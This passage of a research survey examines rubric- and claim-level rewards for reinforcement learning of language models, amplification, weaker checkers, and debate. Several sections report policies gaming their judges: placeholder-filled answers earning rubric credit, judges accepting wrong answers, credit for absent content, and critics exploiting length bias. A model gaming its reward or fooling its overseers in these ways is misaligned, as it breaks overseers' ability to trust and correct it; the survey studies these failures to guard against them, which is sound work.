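Separating the two sources of gain requires a training run that removes the documents but keeps the splitting, to see how much of the gain remains. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* does not include such a run. Hiding the passage from the judge would not be enough, because GPT-OSS-120B wrote the criteria with access to the passage, and the rubric would still contain much of the information.

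Gunjal and colleagues' HealthBench experiment comes closer. Rubrics that a model wrote without seeing the reference answer produced about two thirds of the gain that came from rubrics based on it. The judge also had to infer more, because neither it nor the model that wrote the rubrics had the right answer. But some of the gain without the reference answer may be due to HealthBench's own use of rubrics.

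Tian and colleagues tested two claim-level rewards, one that checked claims against Wikipedia and one that used no retrieval and scored each claim by how consistently the model answered a question about it. The second also made the model more accurate, although its checker had no facts that the policy lacked. The checker's extra strength came from asking the same model many times, which is a modest form of amplification, though a model can also be consistently wrong. The two versions differed in their scoring rules as well as their evidence, so comparing them doesn't show exactly what the documents contributed.

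In the Binary RAR experiments, a judge without documents made long answers less accurate, but that result doesn't help here because the judge rated overall quality. Akhter and colleagues ran the opposite test, keeping the evidence the same and adding the split into parts. When the model supplied its own verdicts on the parts, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

A cleaner experiment would use tasks where everything relevant is in the prompt, such as a long contract and a question about what it permits. The policy and the checker would then have the same information. If they were also the same model, a reward from split-up checks could beat a reward from a single reading only because the splitting helped.

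### Whether looking something up counts

A good reply to all this is that looking things up was always part of the plan. The copies in Ought's thought experiment have computers, and the asker in the eye surgery example relies on Reddit posts and a clinical trial report. Every chain of subquestions has to end in something a judge can settle directly, and reading a page is about as direct as a check can be. Barring an overseer from looking things up would handicap it for no good reason.

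A checker with a search engine is partly a copy of the model with more time, because a policy writing from memory could often have found the same page if it had been allowed to search. Public search is therefore a more natural part of amplification than a hidden passage or a reference answer, which the overseer has only because someone chose it in advance. A search checker needs nobody to prepare the answer, as long as the relevant text exists.

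The reply is convincing for questions at the bottom of the tree. In Ought's example, though, the asker also had to realise that the trial report was worth consulting, and then work out what it implied about two competing lists of factors. Most claim-level rewards involve neither step, because the claim determines the search and the verdict goes straight into a formula. Unlike a checker with a search engine, Ought's film-review judges saw only quotations and knew less than the experts whose arguments they judged, so they had to rely on reasoning about the argument.

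Look-ups would help with the pharmacy claim too. A checker could find the hospital's patient numbers, the distance between departments and how long the walk takes. But none of these are in the claim, so an overseer would have to think to ask for them and then do the calculation.

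## Whether the checker is weaker than the model it grades

Suppose a model correctly calculates that moving the pharmacy would cut the average wait by ten minutes. If the checker can't follow the calculation, a plausible wrong answer will earn the same reward as the correct one. Christiano's scheme therefore requires the overseer, taken as a whole, to be more capable than the model it trains. At first, a person alone is capable enough. Later, the person gets help from copies of the current model, which should keep the overseer ahead as long as each round of training improves the model only modestly.

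In most published experiments on claim-level and rubric rewards, the checker is either larger than the policy or a commercial model of undisclosed size. Experiments with a clearly weaker checker are rare, although people often describe these checkers as weaker than the policy.

### A weak checker inside a strong overseer

The requirement applies to the overseer, so an individual checker can be weaker than the policy. Suppose a policy solves 80 percent of a set of mathematics problems and a checker solves only 60 percent. The checker may judge whole solutions poorly. But if it judges a single line correctly 99 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will judge every line correctly in about 90 percent of ten-line solutions. An overseer that has the checker judge each line separately could then judge many solutions that the checker could not have found itself.

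A checker weaker than the model it grades would be the most interesting case for amplification, because the overseer's advantage would come from splitting the work.

Arbital's article *Informed oversight* points out that an overseer can misjudge even a weaker model's output, because the model may have done reasoning that the overseer did not. In one of its examples, a model earns rewards for partial Sudoku solutions, which are good only if they fit some solution to the whole puzzle. The model may have solved the puzzle before submitting part of it, and an overseer that sees only that part may have to solve the puzzle itself to judge it. A policy has a similar advantage over checkers that read its answer but not its reasoning.

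A policy also doesn't have to be clever to fool its checker. Training samples many responses and reinforces those that score well, so it can find a weakness in the checker even if the policy is far too limited to look for one.

### Who grades whom

Two recent rubric experiments used very different checkers for policies of similar size. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters and used GPT-4o-mini as the checker. In *EvoLM* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote both the responses and the criteria, and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was the checker. The table compares these with systems from earlier sections. Sizes are in billions of parameters, and OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.4-mini.

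| System | Policy | Checker | What the checker has that the policy lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Kulikov and colleagues | 8 | 70 for claims, 8 for relevance | Google results and greater size for claims; a reference answer for relevance |
| Binary RAR | 4 or 8 | 32 | Stored web pages, greater size |
| Viswanathan and colleagues | 7 | 72 | A checklist, programs, greater size |
| *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* | 8 | 20 | A hidden source passage, a rubric, greater size |
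| Gunjal and colleagues | 7 | GPT-4o-mini | A rubric, usually based on a reference answer |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | 7, 14 or 32 | GPT-4o-mini; also GPT-OSS-120B for the smallest policy | A rubric |
| Yang and colleagues | 1.7, 4 or 8 | GPT-4o-mini | A rubric |
| Fan and Yoon, tests of ordinary checkers | 8 | GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.4-mini | A rubric by physicians |
| *EvoLM* | 8 | 1.7 | Only the criteria, which the 8-billion-parameter model wrote |

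In both claim-level systems, the claim checker is at least four times the size of the policy, so the common description of the checker as weaker than the model it grades is wrong for them. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' relevance judge is the same size as the policy and may be the weaker of the two after training. EvoLM is the only system in the table whose main checker is clearly smaller than the policy.

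Size is only a rough guide to how well a model checks. Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues had several candidate checkers grade the 7-billion-parameter policy's medical responses, then compared their marks with those of a panel of stronger models. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion at a time, agreed with the panel on 62 percent of criteria, and 37 percent of its marks gave credit that wasn't deserved. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B agreed on 90 percent, almost as many as GPT-OSS-120B, which is six times its size.

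The experiments also differ from the situation that worries safety researchers, in which a company is training the most capable model in existence and has no better model to check it. A university team with an 8-billion-parameter policy can easily rent a better checker. Large AI companies publish little about which models grade which during training. One exception, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026), describes using the previous generation of a model to judge the next as a natural way for development to proceed. This is a statement about what companies might do and does not show how Google trains its products.

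### Two judges every 20 steps

Yang and colleagues tracked reward gaming by having a second, stronger judge mark the policy's answers throughout training. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, once on medical rubrics and once on science rubrics, with close to 30 criteria per rubric. GPT-4o-mini checked each response against all its criteria in one call, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it judged satisfied.

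Every 20 steps, the policy also answered test questions with rubrics it had not trained on. The medical run used the hard part of HealthBench, and the science run used ResearchQA, a set of research questions. Both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from Anthropic, graded the answers. Claude costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, so it was affordable for occasional tests but not for training.

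Both judges' scores rose at first. In the medical run, Claude's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72 percent. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. In the science run, Claude's score fell about 22 points from its peak by step 600. GPT-4o-mini's mistakes almost all favoured the policy. At step 600 it passed 88 percent of the medical criteria that describe something good, and Claude rejected nearly half of those passes.

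The size of the gap proves little because Claude might simply grade too harshly, but constant harshness wouldn't explain why Claude's scores fell while the other judge's rose. Claude's errors could still have changed as the policy's style changed, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, but the responses themselves suggest a real decline. Late in training, they consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science response ran to the maximum length.

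As a remedy, Yang and colleagues randomly dropped some of each rubric's criteria from the reward at every training step. They scored all 16 responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria to keep the comparison fair. The idea is that a policy can't rely on a trick that satisfies one criterion if that criterion often doesn't count.

Suppose one response leads its group by four points on a single heavily weighted criterion, and another leads by one point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has an even chance of being dropped, both leads average two points. But the lead that depends on a single criterion disappears half the time, while the broader lead disappears only one time in 16. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not as an established explanation of their results.

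The table shows averages over steps 400 to 600 for Qwen3-8B. "Overcredited" is the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini accepted and Claude rejected.

| Criteria dropped at each step | Medical: Claude's score (%) | Medical: overcredited (%) | Science: Claude's score (%) | Science: overcredited (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 40.4 | 50.4 | 37.3 |
| About 30 percent | 29.2 | 38.9 | 56.8 | 29.8 |
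| About 50 percent | 30.1 | 37.2 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Dropping criteria barely changed the best score during training but reduced the later decline. In science, scores still fell 16 to 18 points from their peaks. Dropping about 60 percent of the medical criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained.

The medical gains may be due to chance. In the largest one Yang and colleagues report, the 4-billion-parameter policy's score rose three points, from 23.2 to 26.2, when they dropped half the criteria. This is one of the few settings they ran twice, and the other run scored 23.1. The gain of six to seven points in science is more convincing, though it comes from single runs.

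Many rubrics state the same requirement more than once, which limits the effect of dropping criteria at random. In a rubric on nursemaid's elbow, a childhood injury, two differently worded criteria give the same peak age of two to three years. If a rubric states a requirement three times and each statement has an even chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together. They report gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points over dropping them independently, but the largest gain again comes from the repeated medical setting. In the earlier pair of runs there, dropping criteria independently scored 1.1 points higher.

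### Credit for content that isn't there

Fan and Yoon found their checkers giving what they call vacuous credit, which is credit for information or an action that the response leaves out entirely. In one case, a patient asked how often to have checkups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule depended on the region. The rubric required the response to ask where the patient lived. The policy wrote only that guidelines differ between regions, but the checker marked the criterion as satisfied.

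To measure how much a checker's verdict depends on the required content, they took 1,000 responses that had earned credit during training. GPT-5.5 made two edited versions of each. For one, it removed everything needed to satisfy the criterion and kept the generic statements, and it did the reverse for the other. The ordinary checkers then marked both versions.

| Checker | Credit kept without the required content (%) | Credit kept without generic statements (%) |
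|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0 | 93.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8 | 95.0 |

After GPT-5.5 removed the required content, GPT-4o-mini withdrew credit in only 18 percent of cases. The newer GPT-5.4-mini withdrew credit more often but still kept most of its awards. If GPT-5.5 sometimes left traces of the content, these figures overstate the problem somewhat.

Credit for something a response never did can reverse the direction of an update. Suppose four responses to a prompt earn 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. The first is above the average of 0.5, so GRPO makes it more likely. If 0.2 of its reward was for something it never did, its correct reward is 0.4 and the correct average is 0.45, so GRPO should have made it less likely.

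Fan and Yoon also trained Qwen3-8B with each of the two checkers. In both runs the reward rose while the scores from three stronger models fell overall, so using a newer checker evidently did not solve the problem.

Their remedy, MetaRubric, gives credit only when the checker finds both the required content and evidence for it. When they removed the evidence checks, Qwen3-4B's score on the hard part of HealthBench fell by 1.2 points. But the full method scored 13.0, no better than the 13.3 from a variant of GRPO without MetaRubric's additions. Changing how the policy learns from its rewards may therefore produce much of the same gain, even if the rewards remain flawed. Each figure comes from a single training run.

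### Changing one model at a time

Yang and colleagues, and Fan and Yoon, compared GPT-4o-mini with stronger judges, but neither group showed that it was weaker than the policy. It is therefore unclear whether a policy exploits its checker because the checker is weaker than the policy or because the checker is not very good.

Two sets of medical experiments give no sign that larger policies exploit a fixed checker more, as they should if relative ability were decisive. Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the checker. The share of newly gained credits that the panel rejected rose by about 25 points for all three. In Yang and colleagues' medical runs, GPT-4o-mini overcredited the smallest policy on 57.6 percent of criteria, the middle one on 47.1 percent and the largest on 40.4 percent, though a better policy also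 fails fewer criteria, which leaves less for the checker to credit wrongly.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, set out to separate the two explanations. Wang trained two small policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. A judge read each whole solution without seeing the correct answer, and the reward depended on the judge's confidence that the final answer was right. Wang then compared the judge's verdicts with the correct answers. The table gives results for the smaller policy, which initially solved 33 percent of the test problems.

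| Judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start (%) | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 (%) | Policy's accuracy after 150 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 43 | 99 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 45 | 99 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 27 | 86 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 16 | 47 | 33 |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 27 | 89 | 21 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 28 | 76 | 30 |

Every judge in the table is larger than the policy, but all of them came to accept many more wrong answers. Being stronger than the policy therefore offers limited protection. Judges of about the same size also differed widely, and their initial accuracy doesn't fully explain why. The larger OLMo-2 judge and the Llama judge started out almost equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the OLMo-2 judge ended up accepting 89 percent of wrong answers and the Llama judge 76 percent.

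One comparison counts directly against the idea that a judge's ability relative to the policy determines how quickly the policy learns to fool it. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a bigger lead over the smaller policy, in both size and measured skill, than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the larger one. Yet the smaller policy took only about 26 steps to get its judge to accept half of the wrong answers the judge had originally rejected, while the larger policy took about 90. Across all 12 judge-policy pairs, how far the judge was eventually fooled was more closely related to its own accuracy than to its lead over the policy, but 12 pairs are too few to rule out either explanation.

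Wang also paired the larger policy with a judge less than half its size. That judge was fooled no faster than a 1.5-billion-parameter judge. But it was not clearly weaker than the policy, since it could solve 58.5 percent of the problems itself, compared with the policy's 61 percent.

Rubric experiments give conflicting results on how much the choice of checker matters. *Judging the Judges* (2026) trained the same small Qwen model on the same rubrics with each of five judges. HealthBench scores ranged from 0.296 to 0.339, and GPQA scores from 0.345 to 0.406. *QUBRIC* (2026) found comparable results from judges with 32 and 235 billion parameters and from a commercial judge. It concludes that a judge's general ability matters less than how reliably it applies the rubric. This conclusion would fit both sets of results if the five judges in *Judging the Judges* differed in reliability.

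### Training with a judge that falls behind

In 2023, OpenAI researchers led by Collin Burns published the best-known early test of supervision by a weaker model, which they called weak-to-strong generalization. They fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. GPT-4 outperformed its teacher on many language tasks because it already had much of the relevant ability and did not copy all the teacher's mistakes. A weak teacher therefore does not strictly limit what its student can do. But the labels were fixed, and training did not reward GPT-4 for discovering where the teacher was wrong, whereas reinforcement learning does reward a policy for this.

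Kenton and colleagues tested the reinforcement learning case with much more capable models. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash as the policy, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The task was competition mathematics, and they used the correct answers only to measure the results. The judge solved 66.7 percent of the test problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so the judge became the weaker model only during training.

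With the judge alone, the policy reached 72.6 percent accuracy, well above the judge's own. A judge can evidently train a policy to outperform it, at least where checking is easier than solving. But the policy then learned to write solutions that the judge wrongly accepted, and its accuracy fell while its reward rose. A developer without the correct answers wouldn't have known when to stop training.

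Kenton and colleagues then added a critic. One copy of the policy wrote a solution, another argued that it was wrong, and the judge read both. Each copy's reward was its share of the judge's eight votes, so if six favoured the solution, the first copy received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. This is a simple form of debate, a proposed method in which models argue against each other to help a weaker judge. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near its peak for much longer than without the critic. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so adding the critic closed about 45 percent of the original gap.

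This setup comes closer to amplification than most claim-level rewards, because a copy of the policy makes a weaker judge more effective. The critic can also point the judge to one doubtful step. But the judge still reads the whole solution and gives a single verdict, so the experiment doesn't test whether combining many small verdicts would work as well.

The critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. Limiting critiques to 150 words fixed this but prevented the critic from explaining complicated errors. With an even weaker judge, the policy learned to exploit it faster, but letting the author reply to the critic made up for this.

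*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examined when a critic helps a judge on code and logic problems, without any training. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its points instead of just summarising them. When critic and judge were about equally good, debate made no difference, so a second copy of a weak checker may be of little use as its critic. Additional replies made no measurable difference in these tests, although they did in Kenton and colleagues' training runs.

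When the policy is the strongest model available, there is also no better judge to detect a decline in its quality. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They have the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less likely it is to produce those responses without the rubric. As the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria, the difference should shrink. In their runs with GPT-4o-mini, the signal stopped improving within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked, while GPT-4o-mini's own scores did not indicate a problem. But they confirmed this using stronger judges, so they could not show that the signal works when none exists.

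### Whether splitting makes up for a weak checker

To test whether decomposition narrows the gap, researchers would need to train the same policy with four rewards, using a weak and a strong checker, each with and without decomposition. If a weak checker judging separate claims or criteria matched a strong one judging whole responses, decomposition would have compensated for the weaker checker. None of these experiments includes all four rewards, but several cover part of the comparison.

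*EvoLM* offers the most encouraging result. It compared checkers of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters for training an 8-billion-parameter policy that also wrote the criteria. The 1.7-billion-parameter checker produced the best policy, which averaged 69.3 percent on a set of standard tests, while policies trained with larger checkers averaged between 66.5 and 69.0 percent. Even the smallest checker, which was too weak to apply the criteria reliably, produced a policy that averaged 67.9 percent. The paper suggests that larger checkers can still grade with vague criteria, so training does less to make the policy write precise ones.

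This overseer combines a weak checker with a criteria writer that is as capable as the policy. Amplification works in much the same way when a model divides a task among simpler helpers. But the differences between checkers are small, and if even an unreliable checker does nearly as well as the others, the tests may not depend much on the quality of the checking.

Small checkers can also become much better with training. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 models on one rubric criterion at a time. When the 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote out its verdicts on science questions, its macro-F1 score was 0.443, measured against GPT-4o's verdicts. The researchers then left the model unchanged and trained a simple classifier to read the verdict from its internal activity. This raised the score to 0.835, compared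 with 0.609 for the 8-billion-parameter model when it wrote out its verdicts.

When used as a reward, the small model with its classifier raised a policy's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643. The 8-billion-parameter checker raised it to 0.594 and took almost 11 times as long to compute the rewards. Both checkers marked one criterion at a time, so splitting doesn't explain the difference. The classifier was trained on roughly 15,000 of GPT-4o's verdicts, so part of the small checker's success came from a much stronger model. Developers can use this method to save money, but it won't help them supervise a policy that is already better than every available teacher.

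*Open Rubric System* (2026) reports that judging by explicit criteria gives a better training signal than a single score. The judge's ability still mattered, since the system's average score on tests of judging rose from 84.9 with a 30-billion-parameter model to 89.4 with a 235-billion-parameter one. In the training runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini still made mistakes when it graded with rubrics, many of them caused by criteria with several parts. Splitting such criteria might help a weak checker, but a better checker can't make up for requirements that the rubric leaves out. With GPT-OSS-120B as the checker, the panel still preferred the untrained model's medical answers on 78.4 percent of prompts when it judged without the rubric.

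One answer from Wang's experiment shows how splitting a solution into separate checks could help. Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge read the whole solution and accepted it with a score of 0.82. The same judge would probably have rejected the sum if asked only whether 5 + 8 + 28 equals 31. Wang did not test this, but repeating the experiment with one question per line would take little compute. Any improvement would come from the splitting alone, because the judge would be no larger and would have no documents to consult.

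## What the trained model learns, and whether it helps the next checker

In amplification, distillation should move the overseer's ability into the model, and the improved model should then strengthen the next overseer, so one good training run is not enough. Claim-level and rubric training can fall short at either step. The policy may learn to do less than the overseer can, or developers may never use the improved policy to check anything.

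### What a verdict passes on

A reward scores the policy's response but doesn't show how to correct it. Suppose the policy writes that Bellevue Hospital opened in 1740. The checker may have a page with the correct year, 1736, but the policy receives only a slightly lower reward. Training can make "1736" more likely only if the policy already writes it sometimes. Even if the policy learned the date this way, it would be of little use in a test about other hospitals.

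When a trained policy makes fewer factual errors on new questions, it has probably learned to choose better among claims it could already have written, rather than learned the missing facts. It may leave out shaky claims or include sound ones that it used to leave out.

Binary RAR left the number of correct claims in a biography almost unchanged, as one would expect if the policy had only learned to omit errors. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' policy made about a quarter more supported claims per answer. The rewards could explain this difference, because Binary RAR gives no credit for an extra true claim, while the other reward favors adding a claim if it is likely enough to pass. A policy can respond to that incentive without learning anything new, by including facts it could already produce but usually left out, and some of the extra claims may be filler.

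### Learning which steps to trust

Luo and colleagues designed their method in *Only Say What You Know* to improve selection alone. It uses supervised training, not reinforcement learning:

1. The model answers a question, writing out its reasoning first.
2. VeriScore splits each reasoning step into claims and searches for evidence on each one. A step gets the label "reliable" if a large enough share of its claims is supported, and "unreliable" otherwise.
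3. GPT-5 rewrites the final answer so that it depends only on the reliable steps, with instructions to add nothing new.
4. The model learns to write the reasoning, the labels and the rewritten answer.

After training, the model labels its own steps as it writes, without a search engine. Training on about 5,000 Reddit questions raised the combined score for precision and detail, averaged over five benchmarks, from 67.5 to 73.1 for Qwen3-14B and from 61.5 to 71.8 for Llama-3.1-8B. Both models scored higher than when trained with the VeriScore reward or Binary RAR. GPT-5 reviewed 1,000 of the rewritten answers and found 96 percent fully supported by the original reasoning and answer, which suggests that the rewriting added few new facts, although GPT-5 was reviewing its own work.

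Learning to label doubtful steps helped little unless the model also acted on the labels. When Qwen3-14B learned the labels but kept its original answers, it averaged 68.0, half a point above the untrained model. Luo and colleagues switched some of the labels and showed that they affect what the trained model writes. Marking unreliable steps as reliable made the answers longer, and the reverse made them shorter. Training shortened the Qwen models' answers by 56 to 63 percent and their reasoning by no more than 13 percent.

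A further test gives a sense of how much selection can achieve. Luo and colleagues also gave the models retrieved documents, which supply the facts they lack. These are the scores on biographies:

| Model | Untrained | Trained to select | Untrained, with documents | Trained, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 39.9 | 49.7 | 84.4 | 86.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 43.5 | 54.7 | 87.6 | 89.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.2 | 61.1 | 81.3 | 88.3 |

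Selection added 10 to 13 points and documents added 33 to 45, so the errors in these biographies came mostly from missing knowledge. But on FAVA, a set of broader questions, documents added 2 to 11 points and selection added 2 to 12. VeriScore supplied both the training labels and the test scores, so these results may overstate how well the method works.

The smaller models also had a training stage in which a larger model guided them word by word. With Qwen3-14B as the teacher, Qwen3-8B's average rose from 69.1 to 70.6. Its biography score stayed at about 49.7, so it evidently learned few facts about people from the larger model.

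### Rewarding a model for what it already knows

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, or KLCF, comes from Baidu and deliberately ties the reward to the model's existing knowledge. Before training, the untrained model answers each question eight times. A checker compares the claims in those answers with Wikipedia, and the supported ones, minus duplicates and unimportant details, become a checklist for the question. The supported and refuted claims also serve as training data for a small model that estimates whether a claim is true without looking it up. In the main version, the factual part of the reward is

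*R* = ¼ · recall + ¼ · precision + ½ · truthfulness

Recall is the share of checklist facts that the answer states correctly. Precision is the number of checklist facts the answer gets right divided by the number it either gets right or contradicts. Truthfulness is the small model's average estimate over all the answer's claims. Other terms cover format, length and general quality.

Pooling eight answers makes the checklist much more complete. If the model mentions a fact in 30 percent of its answers, there is a 94 percent chance that at least one answer in eight will mention it. Training then pushes each single answer towards the combined content of all eight. In this respect KLCF resembles amplification followed by distillation, because eight copies and a search produce a better target than one copy could. But each copy only recalls facts on its own, without building on what the others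 found.

The table shows what each part of the reward contributed when the researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B. Recall here compares the number of supported claims with a target of 32, and the win rate is against the untrained model.

| Reward | FActScore (%) | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | LongFact win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.8 | 0.66 | 0.44 | – |
| Checklist only | 48.8 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 95.0 |
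| Truthfulness only | 69.6 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 36.8 |
| Both | 61.2 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 94.6 |

When rewarded only for truthfulness, the model avoided errors by saying much less. Adding the checklist to the reward gave it an incentive to keep including facts it had learned. On LongFact, where the target is 64 supported claims, the combined reward raised recall from 0.61 to 0.78.

That increase matters for interpreting Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' result. The untrained model had written every fact on KLCF's checklists at least once in eight attempts, yet training still produced many more supported claims on new questions. An increase in supported claims therefore doesn't prove that a model has gained new knowledge. Some outside information did enter KLCF's training, because the truthfulness model learned from verdicts based on Wikipedia. But the KLCF paper describes the aim as getting the model to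 express honestly what it has already learned, and it acknowledges that treating the model's knowledge as the boundary could reinforce its mistakes.

### When better choices amount to a new ability

A model that has learned to select, and so holds back when it is unsure, is a better assistant to an overseer. Akhter and colleagues' results suggested that a model combining verdicts can work around an "unverified" verdict more easily than a confident mistake.

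The trained policy is still not a distilled version of the overseer, which in these experiments could use a search engine to find out whether a claim was true, even about a person the policy knew nothing about. After training, the policy still has no search engine and can at best predict whether its claim would pass. When Chen, Asai and colleagues made their trained policy answer every PopQA question, it got almost exactly as many right as before training. If the overseer's ability had passed into the policy, that number should have risen.

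In reasoning, the distinction between gaining a new ability and using existing ones more reliably is less sharp. If a problem takes ten steps and the policy picks the right step half of the time, it will solve the problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises its success at each step to 95 percent, it will solve the problem 60 percent of the time. This looks like a new ability to a user, although the policy could already take every one of those steps. Most facts in a biography don't build on one another in this way, so better choices lead to a shorter or fuller list of the same facts. Claim-level training has mostly dealt with text of that kind, where amplification helps least.

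### A learner that helps to train itself

Christiano and colleagues ran the full loop in 2018 on five small algorithmic tasks. In each task, the learner receives a large body of data, such as a network of 64 points, and answers questions about it. A hand-coded program, the decomposer, stands in for the person who splits questions. It never has access to all the data, but it can send the learner subquestions and can always get correct answers to a few elementary questions. The last column gives the number of times each experiment consulted the decomposer.

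| Question | How the decomposer splits it | Consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Where does an item end up after *k* rounds of a fixed shuffle? | Ask where it is after half the rounds, then where an item at that place ends up after the other half | 7,000 |
| What is the value of a variable defined through other variables? | Look up the definition and ask for the value of each variable in it | 6,000 |
| What do a function's values add up to over all binary strings that fit a pattern? | Fill the first open place with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
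| What label belongs to the tree that contains this point? | Ask for a point on the way to the labelled one, then for the label of that point's tree | 20,000 |
| How far is it from one point in a network to another? | Ask for the first point on the way, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |

For example, to find where item 5 ends up after 20 shuffles, the decomposer first asks the learner where item 5 is after 10. If the learner answers place 41, the decomposer asks where an item at place 41 would be after 10 more, and gives the learner's second reply as the answer. The learner then trains to answer the 20-shuffle question directly. Its answers about 10 shuffles came from earlier training, on targets that the decomposer built from answers about 5 shuffles.

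The chain starts with two or three shuffles, which the decomposer can work out from elementary questions alone. Once the learner has learned those, it can help the decomposer with 4 to 7 shuffles, then 8 to 15, 16 to 31 and finally 32 to 63. Nobody tells the learner the correct answer to any of these questions.

The rule for network distances is closer to factored evaluation. To improve the learner's guess about the first point on a route, the decomposer takes one suggestion from the learner and compares it with either another of the learner's suggestions or a random neighbouring point. It uses elementary questions to confirm that both candidates are next to the start, then asks the learner which is closer to the destination and keeps that one. The learner's own distance estimates therefore determine which of its suggestions it will learn from. If the answers contradict each other, the decomposer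 can return a question mark instead of guessing.

Consulting a person millions of times would be impossible, so Christiano and colleagues trained a second model to imitate the decomposer's splits, and that model did nearly all the splitting. To answer subquestions, they used a copy of the learner with its parameters averaged over roughly the last 1,000 batches, which early experiments suggested was more stable than using the newest version. They increased the task size from 8 to 64 in steps, moving up each time the learner could predict at least 85 percent of its overseer's answers.

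The learner learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than a model trained on correct answers. That model needed tens of millions of labelled examples, whereas amplification needed the 6,000 to 24,000 consultations per task shown in the table and about twice as much computation per question. On the shuffling task, the learner's accuracy at every depth was lower than that of the overseer (the decomposer with the learner's help) and rose with it. Accuracy fell somewhat with each further level, because the overseer needs several correct subanswers. If the learner answers about 98 percent of 10-shuffle questions correctly, an overseer that relies on two of those answers will be right about 96 percent of the time.

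Christiano and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their experiments. A programmer supplied ways of splitting the tasks that were known to work, so the experiments don't show whether people can split messy problems or whether a model can learn how they do it. Every task had an answer that a program could calculate. The learner was trained to imitate its overseer's answers, not to maximize a reward, so training did little to push it toward mistakes that the overseer would accept. The elementary questions at the bottom of the tree always got correct answers, whereas search snippets are not that reliable.

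### Policies that never learn to check

Most claim-level and rubric training does not use the trained model to help the next checker. The checker stays fixed throughout training, and afterward developers release or evaluate the policy. The next experiment usually starts with whichever checker is then best or cheapest.

Using the trained policy as the next checker might not help much. In the 2018 experiments, the researchers chose the mix of training questions so that every subquestion had a reasonable chance of coming up. A policy trained to write biographies, by contrast, never practises the checker's task of reading ten search results and deciding whether they support a claim. Luo and colleagues' model comes a little closer because it learns to judge its own reasoning steps, and its labels matched the facts better than those of an untrained model of the same size. But it uses the labels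 only to decide what to put in its own answer.

Kimi K2, a large open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, was trained both to write responses and to judge them. For requests without a checkable answer, the model wrote several responses and then acted as the critic, comparing them in pairs against a set of rubrics. Some rubrics stated general values such as clarity and relevance, some were meant to prevent reward gaming, and people wrote others for particular kinds of request. The critic could weigh most of these rubrics against its own judgement.

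Moonshot also kept updating the critic during training, using the responses the model produced as it trained on mathematics, coding and other tasks where a program can check the result. This practice on problems with definite answers is meant to make the critic better at judging essays and advice too. The policy and the critic therefore improve together, but the critic's new ability comes from tasks with checkable results, not from splitting hard judgements into easier ones. The critic still compares whole responses. The published results describe the finished model, so they don't show whether the critic judged open-ended responses better in later rounds than in earlier ones.

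### Rubrics that change with the policy

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) updated the criteria during training but not the models that write and apply them. They trained an 8-billion-parameter research agent, which searches the web and scientific papers before writing a long report with citations. Each question starts with criteria based on an initial search, and these stay in use throughout. At every training step, GPT-4.1 reads the agent's latest reports and search results and writes new criteria. Some reward useful facts the agent has found that the rubric lacks. Others penalise bad behaviour, such as copying sources word for word to get a better citation score. GPT-4.1-mini marks each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1.

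To keep the list short, the method drops any new criterion on which all the reports get the same mark and keeps those whose marks vary most. The rubric therefore gets harder as the agent improves, because a requirement that every report meets no longer distinguishes between them.

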